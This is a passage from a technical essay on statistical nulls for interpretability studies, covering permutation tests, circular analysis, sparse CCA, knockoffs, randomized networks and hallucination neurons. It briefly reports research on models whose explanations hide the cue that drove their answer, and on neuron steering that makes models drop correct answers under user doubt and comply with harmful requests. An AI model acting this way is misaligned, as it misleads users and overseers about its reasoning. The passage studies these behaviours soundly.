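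Shuffling the labels can give a misleadingly small p-value if the selected features stay fixed. Suppose we keep the 20 best of these noise features, flip signs so that their correlations with the labels are all positive, and average them. The average correlates with the labels at about 0.84. If we shuffle the labels but keep the same 20 features, nearly all the shuffled correlations lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and 999 shuffles give a p-value of 0.001. If we instead repeat the selection and sign flips for each shuffle, the new averages also reach about 0.84, and the p-value is around 0.5.

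*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. The error has a long history in cancer research. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* lists many publications that selected genes using the complete dataset and only then cross-validated, so the validation samples had already influenced which genes were chosen.

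### A canonical correlation of 0.99 from noise

In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues related brain scans to symptoms and reported four subtypes of depression. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same analysis to 187 other patients, who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. For each patient they calculated how strongly the signals from pairs of brain regions rose and fell together, which gave 37,675 connectivity measures. They kept the 150 measures with the highest rank correlation with any of 17 symptoms, then ran ordinary CCA between those measures and the symptoms.

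They then tested the result in three ways. The first was the standard formula, which ignores the selection. The second was a permutation test that shuffled the symptoms 1,999 times and repeated the selection and the CCA after each shuffle. The third was ten-fold cross-validation, which selects and fits on nine tenths of the patients, measures the correlation on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth.

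| Result | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation in the sample | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| p-value from the standard formula | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| p-value from shuffling, with selection repeated | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Average correlation in held-out patients | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The patterns were also unstable. When Dinga and colleagues left out one patient and repeated the selection and the CCA, the contributions of individual measures changed greatly.

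The number of variables was also a problem, because the 150 measures and 17 symptoms together nearly equalled the number of patients. Even 150 normally distributed measures picked at random from pure noise would give a first canonical correlation of about 0.985. The standard formula for the p-value is also inaccurate with so many variables. It uses Wilks's statistic, which combines all the canonical correlations, and assumes that in noise this statistic has a mean of 2,550 and a standard deviation of 71. The true mean for noise of this size is about 3,290, so the formula would give a p-value below 0.0001 even without any selection. Shuffling the data and repeating both the selection and the CCA corrects for the selection and for the formula's error. Repeating only the CCA on shuffled data, with the 150 measures fixed, would have separated the two effects, but Dinga and colleagues do not report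 this test.

Dinga and colleagues caution that a failure to find the same patterns could come from differences between their study and the original. Their patients were less severely ill, and 18% were in remission, whereas the original patients had active depression that had resisted treatment. The symptom questionnaire, the scanners and some of the image processing also differed. They also point to indirect evidence for a real relationship in the original study. When Drysdale and colleagues assigned 92 further patients to subtypes using only their scans, the symptoms of each subtype resembled those in the first sample. Dinga and colleagues conclude that the method can produce very high and apparently significant correlations when no relationship exists, and that the significance of the original correlations remains unconfirmed.

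### Shuffling the whole procedure

To test a screen followed by sparse CCA, we write the entire analysis as one function and run it on the real scores and on every shuffled version:

```
function ANALYSE(X, Y):
    for each candidate number of components k:
        for each cross-validation fold:
            screen the components on the training responses
            fit sparse CCA with k components to those responses
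            record the correlation on the held-out responses
    choose the k with the highest average held-out correlation
    screen the components on all responses
    fit sparse CCA with the chosen k
    return the canonical correlation

T = ANALYSE(X, Y)
for b = 1 to B:
    Y_b = the rows of Y in random order
    T_b = ANALYSE(X, Y_b)
p = (1 + number of T_b that are at least T) / (B + 1)
```

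The shuffle moves whole rows of **Y**, so the scores for one response stay together. Refusal and harmfulness scores may correlate, and shuffling each column separately would destroy that correlation as well as the link to the components. If the data contain ten answers to each prompt, each set of ten should move as a block, since the answers are not independent.

The p-value is valid even if the analysis inside the function is poor. Suppose a researcher screens on all the responses before cross-validating, which makes the held-out correlations too high. If every shuffle contains the same leak, the shuffled results are also too high, and the comparison remains fair. The leak can still lead to a bad choice of *k*.

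Senar, van de Wiel and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations*, point out that the same penalty can keep different numbers of variables in real and shuffled data, and that the canonical correlation in the sample rises with the number kept. They therefore fix the number of non-zero weights and compare correlations on held-out data. A penalty chosen before looking at the scores would also give a valid test, because the same rule applies to every ordering, though the test may be less sensitive. Tuning the penalty on the real scores and then reusing it in the shuffles makes the test invalid, because it gives the real ordering an advantage.

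### Filters that do not use the labels

A filter that uses only the table **X** can stay outside the loop, because shuffling the scores cannot change which components it keeps. Examples are dropping SAE features that are active on fewer than ten responses, or keeping the neurons whose activity varies most over all the responses. Ranking neurons by how much they vary among refusals alone uses the labels, so it has to go inside the loop.

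In *Linked dimensions of psychopathology and connectivity in functional brain networks*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2018) related brain connectivity to 111 psychiatric symptoms in 663 young people. They first kept the 10% of connections that varied most between participants, 3,410 in all. This filter was harmless because it ignored the symptoms. But they then chose the penalties that gave the highest canonical correlation with the real symptoms, and used those same penalties in all 1,000 shuffles. This probably gave the real data only a small advantage over the shuffled data, since they tried only about 100 combinations of penalties, but measuring the advantage would require rerunning the test.

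Xia and colleagues avoid this problem in their second sample. They repeated the analysis on 336 other participants using the penalties from the first sample, so the penalties could not depend on the new participants' symptoms. Three of the four patterns were significant. The exception was psychosis, even though its symptom weights had the highest correlation (0.85) with those in the first sample.

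Geneticists disagree about how safe filters are when the p-values come from formulas. According to *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, a filter leaves the rate of false positives intact if its statistic is independent of the test statistic for genes with no real effect. *Filtering, FDR and power* argues that a filter that removes only noise must be associated with the test statistic, and therefore biases the false discovery rate. In its example, a filter lengthened a study's list of genes from 22 to 65 at a nominal false discovery rate of 5%. Laboratory checks of 33 of the genes confirmed only 26, and the paper estimates the real rate at 11% to 20%. However, that filter used the fold change, which compares the averages of the two groups, so it depended on the labels. The dispute does not apply to label-blind filters in a shuffling test, because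 the real and shuffled scores are computed on the same set of components.

Choices made by hand are easy to overlook. If a researcher tries the mean, the maximum and the last token as pooling rules and reports whichever gives the highest correlation, they must do the same on every shuffle. This also applies to choosing a layer or a judge model. If the researcher made the choice by looking at plots, code can't repeat it on each shuffle, so they have to test the result on new responses.

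### Testing on responses that played no part in the selection

Sample splitting removes the need to repeat the selection under the null. We select components on one part of the data, fix the list, and test it on the rest. A standard test is then valid because the held-out responses did not influence the list.

Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each stage. Suppose one feature out of 16,384 has a true correlation of 0.4 with refusal, and we have 108 responses. A shuffling test on all 108 responses, with the family-wise error rate at 5%, would detect the feature in about 35% of studies. If we instead select the top 20 features on 54 responses and test those 20 on the other 54 with a Bonferroni correction, the feature passes both stages in only about 20% of studies. The loss can be worse for rare behaviours, because with five examples of cheating, one half of the data will contain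 at most two.

Rare features cause a similar problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a study of SAE features in which 1,200 text sequences were split 60/20/20 for training the autoencoder, selecting features and testing them. The twelve features that first looked most selective responded mainly to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for the planned interventions.

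Cross-validation uses the data more fully than a single split, because every response serves in both selection and testing, but its average result measures the selection procedure rather than a particular list. Each fold selects its own components, so a ten-fold analysis evaluates ten lists, none of which need match the list in the final report. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove a version of this for ordinary linear regression. They show that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same kind, and gives little information about the error of the particular model being assessed. A single split does test a particular list, as long as the researcher does not select again from all the data afterwards.

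The usual error bars are also too narrow, because the folds share training data, which makes their errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, four of them relevant, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

A permutation test can supply the correct null for a held-out correlation. In *Lifespan Normative Models of White Matter Fractional Anisotropy*, Cirstian, Forde and colleagues (2024) used a form of sparse CCA to relate brain measures to four symptom scores in early psychosis. They fixed the penalties in advance because the sample was too small for tuning. Over 1,000 random splits, with 70% of participants for fitting and 30% for testing, the average test correlation was 0.25. The splits reuse the same people,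 so they are not 1,000 independent results. To get a p-value, they shuffled the symptom scores 1,000 times and averaged the test correlation over ten splits each time, which gave *p* = 0.003. A held-out correlation of 0.25 is modest, but it is much better evidence than a correlation of 0.99 in the sample used to fit the weights.

### Second and later canonical pairs

To test a second canonical pair, it is tempting to compare its correlation with the second canonical correlation from each shuffle. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that simple shuffling is valid only for the first pair. When we test the second, both tables still contain the variation that the first pair has already explained, and this variation distorts the shuffled correlations. Their method works in steps:

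1. Run CCA once and replace both tables with their canonical variables, meaning the weighted sums that CCA found. Add the remaining directions of the larger table, which CCA did not use.
2. To test pair *k*, remove the variables that belong to the earlier pairs.
3. Shuffle the rows of what is left, rerun CCA, and compute a p-value as before.
4. Report the largest p-value among pairs 1 to *k* as the p-value for pair *k*.

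In simulations with 100 observations of two sets of unrelated variables, 16 in one and 20 in the other, simple shuffling with each canonical pair judged by its own p-value found at least one significant pair in 18.3% of datasets. The stepwise method did so in 4.7%, close to the intended 5%. Taking the largest p-value without the stepwise removal also gave 4.7% overall, but it declared the second pair significant in 3.4% of datasets, compared with 0.25% for the full method. Omitting the unused directions from the first step raised the overall error rate to 91%.

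The fourth step prevents a weak pair from passing after a stronger one has failed. Cirstian and colleagues' second pair had a test correlation of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.11, while their third had a correlation of 0.02 and a p-value of 0.03. Under this rule, the third pair's p-value would also be 0.11, though they had already set that pair aside as too weak to matter. Winkler and colleagues also rule out applying a false discovery rate correction to the p-values of successive pairs, as Xia and colleagues did, because the smallest p-value may not belong to the strongest pair.

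Removing the effect of a covariate, such as prompt length, from both tables before running CCA causes a further problem. Removing *R* covariates confines the data to *n* − *R* dimensions, but shuffling the rows can spread the data across more, which makes the shuffled correlations too small. Winkler and colleagues fix this by rewriting the adjusted data as *n* − *R* rows that can be shuffled safely. With one or two covariates and several hundred responses, the error should be minor.

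Their simulations used ordinary CCA with more observations than variables, and they say only that sparse versions can "in principle" take its place. Senar and colleagues use a simpler method for sparse CCA, comparing every later pair with the correlations that the first pair reaches in shuffled data. This is conservative because the first pair is the strongest in noise too. In their simulation, with 100 samples and tables of 2,500 and 500 variables, the test correctly found the three real pairs significant and a fourth not significant.

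### A significant result does not validate each weight

Shuffling whole rows of **Y** tests the null that nothing in **X** is related to anything in **Y**. If the test rejects that null, we learn that some association exists, which could come from a single component on a list of 20.

Marginal screening is an exception because a component's marginal correlation depends only on that component and the score. An unrelated component behaves the same whether or not others are related to the score, so comparing each correlation with the shuffled maxima is valid for individual components. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this kind of test to a language model, comparing each SAE feature's average activation between two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 shuffles, the largest differences averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

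Sparse CCA weights lack this property, because each weight depends on all the other components and on the weights of the scores. Suppose component A correlates at 0.50 with refusal, component B correlates at 0.48 with harmfulness, and nothing else is correlated. In the population, the first pair consists of A and refusal, and B's weight in it is zero. But in a sample of 200 responses, B has the higher correlation about 40% of the time and then dominates the first pair. When thousands of components are shuffled, B's weight would usually be tiny, so a test based on shuffled weights would find its large weight in the real sample significant. This would be a false positive because B, although related to behaviour, doesn't belong to the first pair.

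Kessler and Levina (2023), in *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis*, review the alternatives. One corrects the bias of sparse CCA to give confidence intervals for the weights, but only in the first pair. Another tests each variable's correlation with the combined variable instead of its weight. They propose a bootstrap that draws responses with replacement, refits CCA 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of each weight's refitted values as its confidence interval. Because CCA can flip the signs of the weights or swap two pairs, they match each refitted solution to the original before computing the intervals.

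Kessler and Levina tested methods on simulated data with 1,000 observations and, in one set of simulations, 10 or 100 variables on one side and 10 on the other. Those simulations had far more observations and far fewer variables than a dataset with 108 responses and 16,384 features. A researcher with a few thousand responses could use half of them to choose 20 components, which is few enough for the bootstrap, and then apply it to the other half.

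*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method, model-X knockoffs, to control the false discovery rate for SAE features. The method generates an artificial copy of each feature, without using the labels, that has the same relations to the other features. It selects a feature only if the original is sufficiently more useful than its copy for predicting the label. The paper states that the guarantee holds for any distribution, but the copies must reproduce the joint distribution of the features, which is hard to estimate for thousands of sparse features. Unlabelled text can help with this step because it needs no behaviour scores. The method also handles near-duplicates poorly because it tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. It may reject all 30 near-duplicates of a genuine refusal feature because each adds almost nothing to the other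 29.

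## Which null answers which question

To build a null, a researcher removes one thing from the analysis and reruns it with everything else unchanged. If the real result is clearly better, whatever stayed the same cannot explain the difference. The conclusion therefore depends on the choice of null. For example, 20 neurons may predict refusal far better than they predict shuffled labels, yet no better than 20 neurons picked at random from the same layers.

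| Null | Removes | Keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between responses and scores | The components' activity and the set of scores | The association is a coincidence |
| Randomized network | What training put into the weights | The architecture, the texts and their labels | The wording of the texts is enough |
| Random components | The choice of components | The trained network, the labels and the size of the set | Any set of this size would do |
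| Knockoffs | Each component's own contribution to predicting the label | The relations among components | The component adds nothing to the others |
| Added noise columns | Nothing; they provide a benchmark | The whole dataset | A column of random numbers would do as well |
| Covariance-matched directions | The direction's link to the behaviour | The typical spread of the activations | Any direction with that spread would do |

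### Shuffled labels and exchangeable responses

A significant result from shuffled scores rules out coincidence but does not show why the association exists. If the model refuses most questions about weapons, a component that responds to mentions of weapons will correlate with refusal and pass the test.

The test assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if the components and the behaviour are unrelated, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. This assumption holds for single responses to prompts drawn independently from one pool. It fails for ten answers to the same prompt, because they tend to receive similar scores and produce similar activity, and an unrestricted shuffle scatters those similar scores across different prompts.

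Suppose we have 20 prompts with ten answers each, and both the scores and the components depend only on the prompt. The table then has 200 rows, but only 20 are distinct. Among 100,000 unrelated components, the largest correlation will typically be 0.83, the noise level for 20 responses. Free shuffling gives maxima of about 0.31, the noise level for 200 responses, so almost every such study would falsely find a significant component.

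The problem is smaller when answers to the same prompt vary. Let *m* be the number of answers per prompt, and let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ be the correlations between two answers to the same prompt, in the component's activity and in the score. The variance of a chance correlation is then roughly

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}{n}$$

instead of $1/n$. With ten answers per prompt and both correlations at 0.5, 200 responses are worth about 62 independent ones. The best of 100,000 unrelated components then typically reaches 0.54.

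The solution is to move each prompt's ten scores to another prompt as a block. The blocks must be the same size. If they aren't, we can average each prompt's answers into a single row and shuffle the rows. Turns of one conversation also depend on each other, so the whole conversation should be the block. Having few blocks limits how small the p-value can be. Five conversations, for example, have only 120 orderings, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.008 however many responses they contain.

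Shuffling within each prompt tests more narrowly whether a component varies with the behaviour among answers to the same prompt. Each prompt keeps its refusal rate, so a component that only tracks the prompt's topic will not pass. The test uses only prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. It also needs activity recorded during the answer, because a component recorded at the last token of the prompt has the same value for all ten answers.

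### Circular shifts for slow signals

Dependence is harder to handle when each row of the table is a moment in time. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, searched for neurons whose activity follows what a freely moving mouse is doing, such as running or touching an object. They used calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron fires and takes a second or two to fade. Behaviour also changes slowly, and two slow signals often rise and fall together for a while by chance.

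The researchers simulated recordings in which 5% of neuron-behaviour pairs were truly related. When they used standard tests that treat every sample as independent, only 6% to 13% of the detected pairs were truly related, compared with the 5% expected from picking pairs at random.

Pospelov and colleagues shift the whole record of behaviour by a random amount and move the part that runs off the end to the beginning. This removes the alignment between the two records but leaves the slow variation in each intact. Shuffling individual samples would not help, because it would destroy the slow variation that causes the false matches. With the shift, and with strong, reliable signals, 99% of detections were correct for continuous behaviours such as speed, and 92% for behaviours that are either present or absent.

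For each pair, they try 17 or 25 delays between neuron and behaviour and keep the one with the strongest association, but they don't repeat this search in the shifted data. To measure the effect of this omission, they ran the full procedure on data with no real relation, where a threshold of p < 0.001 should let through one pair in 1,000. The table gives the number that passed per 1,000 pairs.

| Data with no real relation | Delay fixed at zero | Best delay chosen | Best delay, plus minimum effect |
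|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifted by 25–75% of the recording | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| One mouse's neurons with another's behaviour | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Simulated neurons | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

Choosing the delay raised the false-positive rate about fourfold. Requiring a minimum effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.23 for normally distributed signals, more than offset this increase. Pospelov and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of the 9,598 pairs they accepted in the real recordings are false. Such calibration is a reasonable substitute when repeating a search in every shuffle would take too long.

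A study of language models has the same problem if each row is a token, since neighbouring tokens share a topic and often a sentence. Circular shifts suit a long text that is much the same throughout, but they suit refusals less well, because a refusal usually comes at the start of a response and a shift would move its label to a position where refusals seldom occur. Pairing the labels of one response with the activity from another, as in the test with two mice, keeps each label at its original position.

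### Randomized networks

To test whether training created the signal, we keep the texts and labels, replace the trained weights with random ones, and repeat the analysis. Shuffling the labels cannot test this, because even a network with random weights turns different words into different activations. Its components can therefore correlate with anything that depends on the words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such experiments. The first used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the review was positive. They did the same with 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the network and counted how many did at least as well as the trained one. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable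 from the random networks. The trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a statistically significant difference.

The second experiment predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common class. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer, and it remains after a pass through random layers. The comparison with guessing measures all the information present, so isolating what training added requires the comparison with random networks.

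In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations their names produce in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the activations after the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

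That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random layers damaged information that the embeddings already contained. A network that passed the embeddings through unchanged would explain 45% and also beat the null. To show that the layers add geographical information, we also have to compare their output with the embeddings.

In a study of refusal, we would run the same prompts and responses through the randomized networks. If their best component correlates with refusal as strongly as the trained model's, the wording of the responses is enough to explain the correlation. We could still use the trained model's component as a detector, but this result would undermine a claim that the component reflects the model's decision to refuse.

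The random-network null can test the best correlation or the accuracy of a detector, but it cannot test a specific neuron, because neuron 512 in a random network does not correspond to neuron 512 in the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048, so the computation is manageable for neurons. SAE features require more computation because each random network needs a newly trained autoencoder.

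*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a null that takes less compute: randomly rotating the trained network's activations. A rotation mixes all the coordinates but loses no information, so a linear classifier with a squared penalty on its weights performs exactly as before. The results of marginal screening do change, because each rotated coordinate is an arbitrary mixture of the original ones. If the best original coordinate correlates no more strongly with the behaviour than the best rotated one, the signal is not concentrated in single coordinates.

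### Random components matched by layer and number

A selected set can beat both shuffled labels and randomized networks only because information about the behaviour is widespread in the trained model. We therefore compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size to test whether choosing them this way worked better than choosing at random.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, did this for neurons that predict factual errors. They recorded the neurons at the last token of the prompt, which is part of the chat formatting after the question. Their score is a form of marginal screening. For each neuron, they took the difference between its activation and the input to its gate, averaged this separately over correct and hallucinated answers, and multiplied the gap between the two averages by the length of the neuron's output vector. They ranked the neurons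 on 8,000 samples built from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, and kept as many as the residual stream has dimensions, about 4,000.

They then trained linear classifiers on different sets of neurons. The table gives the AUROC in three-fold cross-validation, with the ranking repeated in each fold.

| Input to the classifier | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
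| Random neurons from all layers (average of 50 sets) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-scoring neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that random neurons did better than the selected ones in all three models, by roughly two, three and five standard deviations of the random sets. This is probably because many of the top neurons carry the same signal, while a random set is more varied. The method would have looked excellent if they had compared the selected neurons only with the lowest-scoring ones. That comparison is easy because neurons rank lowest when their averages barely differ between correct and wrong answers.

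The selection did better with smaller sets. The researchers compared the top 4 to 256 neurons with 250 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Matching by layer matters because later layers predict errors better than early ones, so a method could beat an unmatched random set just by choosing late layers. They tested the neurons on two other question sets not used in the ranking.

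On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every set size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. A linear classifier using just 16 of them outperformed one using the whole final-layer residual stream. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the selected neurons beat the random average in Mistral for sets of up to 64 neurons and slightly in Llama for sets of up to 128, but they did not beat it in Qwen at any size.

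Beating the average of the random sets is also a low standard, since about half of them do so. A stricter test counts how many of the 250 random sets match or beat the selected one and computes a p-value from that count.

For a fair comparison, random SAE features also need to be active about as often as the selected ones. Most SAE features are inactive on most texts, so a random set of 20 may be almost entirely inactive, and nearly any selection will beat it.

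### Knockoffs

Random sets test a selection as a whole. Knockoffs, the artificial copies that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies to SAE features, test each component separately. The copies must meet two conditions:

1. Swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
2. Once we know the real features, the copies carry no further information about the label.

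The second condition is easy to meet, because we generate the copies without looking at the labels. To meet the first, the paper treats the features as normally distributed. With Σ as their covariance matrix and the features centred at zero, it computes

$$\tilde{\mathbf X}=\mathbf X\,(I-s\,\Sigma^{-1})+\mathbf U L^{\top},\qquad LL^{\top}=2sI-s^2\Sigma^{-1},$$

where **U** is a table of independent standard normal numbers. The first term is an altered version of the real activity, and the second adds noise to restore the original variances and covariances. Each copy then has the same covariance with every other feature as its original does. Its covariance with the original itself is lower than the original's variance by *s*, so a larger *s* makes the two easier to tell apart.

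The next step is to fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the features and copies together. Each feature gets a score,

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If the feature adds nothing to the others, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores above *t*. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest *t* for which

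$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le0.1.$$

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either no features or at least ten at this error rate, so it is no use to a researcher who wants a list of five.

The paper tested sentiment in 4,096 film-review samples, using one layer of Pythia-70M. It selected 129 of 512 features, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower.

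The normal model describes these features poorly. The feature with the third-highest score was exactly zero on all but 5.2% of the inputs. The formula adds noise to its copy on every input, so the copy is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The copy is therefore easy to tell from the original, so the first condition fails and the guarantee no longer applies. The harm may be limited, because a linear classifier depends largely on averages and covariances, which the copies do match. One could check this by keeping the real features, generating artificial labels from a known few of them, and counting the false selections, but the paper reports no such check.

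The candidates were limited to the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features because estimating Σ reliably takes more samples than features. This selection did not use the labels, so it does not bias the test, but it excluded more than 98% of the features, including most of the rare ones. It also changed the question to whether a feature adds something to the other 511 candidates, rather than to all the other features.

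The paper overstates some of its conclusions. It treats the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also be rejected because it has a near-duplicate or a weak signal. Near-duplicates reduce power further because they push the smallest eigenvalue of Σ towards zero, and *s* cannot exceed twice that eigenvalue. The paper also describes features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although about half of all useless features with non-zero scores are expected to have negative ones under the method. Finally, it presents the selected features' much higher scores as evidence of a clear separation, but the method selected those features for their high scores.

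### Columns of random noise

A simpler approach adds columns of random numbers to the table and asks which real features outperform them. Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Beat Noise*, call their version NABFS. It works as follows:

1. Add *l* columns of normal random noise, usually between one and five.
2. Draw a sample of rows with replacement, fit a predictive model, and record how important each column is to it. Repeat this 150 times.
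3. In each repetition, subtract the importance of the best noise column from that of each real feature.
4. For each feature, use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to be positive.
5. Correct the p-values for the number of features with the Holm–Bonferroni method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction.

A useless feature that behaves like the noise columns has a $1/(l+1)$ chance of beating them all in any one repetition. The proof is correct, but the repetitions are not independent, because they all draw on the same rows. A feature that matches the labels by chance in the original data will also match them in most resamples.

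The choice of null matters greatly when there are many candidates. With 200 responses, the best of five noise columns typically has a correlation of about 0.11 with the labels. Among 100,000 unrelated components, about 36 will have correlations above 0.25. If importance is the size of the correlation, these components will beat the best noise column in most of the 150 repetitions, and the signed-rank test will give them very small p-values. The maximum over shuffled labels avoids this error because it is the largest of as many noise correlations as there are candidates.

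When Sinha and colleagues tested their method on shuffled labels, it selected no features in any of five datasets. A simple sign test, which counts only the wins, selected at least one feature in 85% of the shuffled versions of one dataset and in every shuffled version of another. But the datasets, which covered subjects such as card fraud and airline satisfaction, had few features compared with a language model.

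Their simulations were less favourable. With 50 features and 1,000 observations, NABFS wrongly selected 12% to 29% of the irrelevant features, depending on how strongly the features were correlated. Some of these selections may be only technically wrong, because a feature with no weight in the model can still correlate with the outcome through other features. With 900 features and fewer observations than that, the rate was 1% to 10%. Even 1% of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B would be about 3,500. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict guarantee for the family-wise error rate.

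### Scrambled labels against covariance-matched directions

The nulls so far concern selection or prediction, but researchers also have to choose a null when they intervene on a model. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model explaining its answer draws on what caused that answer. The model saw a multiple-choice question with a cue, a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

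Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation nevertheless used the cue. He fitted directions in the model's activations that recovered which option the cue had named. In the strongest case, they accounted for 95% of the variance. Editing the activations along such a direction changed the model's output while it was explaining its answer.

One control used a random direction matched to the covariance of the activations, so that it varied about as much as real activity. The fitted direction had a larger effect than this control in all three random seeds, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. By this standard, the explanation used the cue.

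The other control was a new direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels. This direction contained no information about which option the cue had named, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of comparable size. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the identity of the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiment showed neither that the explanation used the cue nor that it did not.

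A likely reason for the difference is that fitting favours certain directions whatever the labels are, and the model may be unusually sensitive to those directions. A random direction doesn't reproduce this bias, even if its covariance is right. Random components matched by layer and number have a similar problem, because a ranking may favour neurons with large activations or long output vectors even when the labels are meaningless. We can correct for this by running the selection on shuffled labels and using the components it picks as the control set.

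The size of the edits also needs checking. In a fourth model, one measure of the cue's effect passed its control, but the real and control edits had changed the activations by different amounts, even though the two directions had been scaled to the same length.

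## What a calibrated selection does and does not show

If a list of 20 neurons passes a permutation test that repeats the whole selection, that is good evidence that neurons on the list vary with the behaviour, at least for prompts like those in the study. Papers often go further and describe the listed neurons as the place where the behaviour arises. That description combines four claims, and a test against noise supports only the first, that the neurons vary with the behaviour.

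| Claim | How to test it | How it can fail when the association is real |
|---|---|---|
| The association is not noise | Shuffle the labels, or use new responses | – |
| The set is stable | Repeat the selection on other samples | Near-duplicates replace each other |
| The set is unique | Remove the set and select again | Other sets carry the same information |
| The set causes the behaviour | Change the components, and compare with changing random ones | The components register the behaviour, but the model does not use them to produce it |

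Several studies of neurons linked to hallucination bear on all four claims.

### The original H-Neurons study

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than one in a thousand feedforward neurons are enough to predict whether a model's answer is hallucinated. To find these "H-neurons", they trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on each neuron's contribution to its layer's output and selected the neurons with positive weights. Each response gave two training examples, one for the words that carry the answer and one for the remaining words. Only the answer words of hallucinated responses counted as positive examples, which discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that are active whenever the model states an answer.

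The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on H-neurons. The figures in brackets are for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50%. All the classifiers were trained on TriviaQA. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with an invented name.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
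|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The BioASQ column is the clearest evidence for the first claim, because those questions played no part in the selection. Noise would not produce a consistent advantage of 7 to 17 points on a new dataset. The main exception in the table is Llama 3.1 8B, whose classifier did worse than guessing on questions about invented things.

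Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model answered. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed false information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, or answered a harmful request. All four rates generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, increasing the factor from 0 to 3 raised the rates by about 7 to 9 points on average.

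The H-neurons paper concludes that these neurons control a general tendency to comply. Its experiment does not directly test whether they cause false answers to ordinary questions, the behaviour used to select them. The paper also describes no matching experiment with random neurons, so part of the effect could come simply from disturbing the model.

### Stability under resampling

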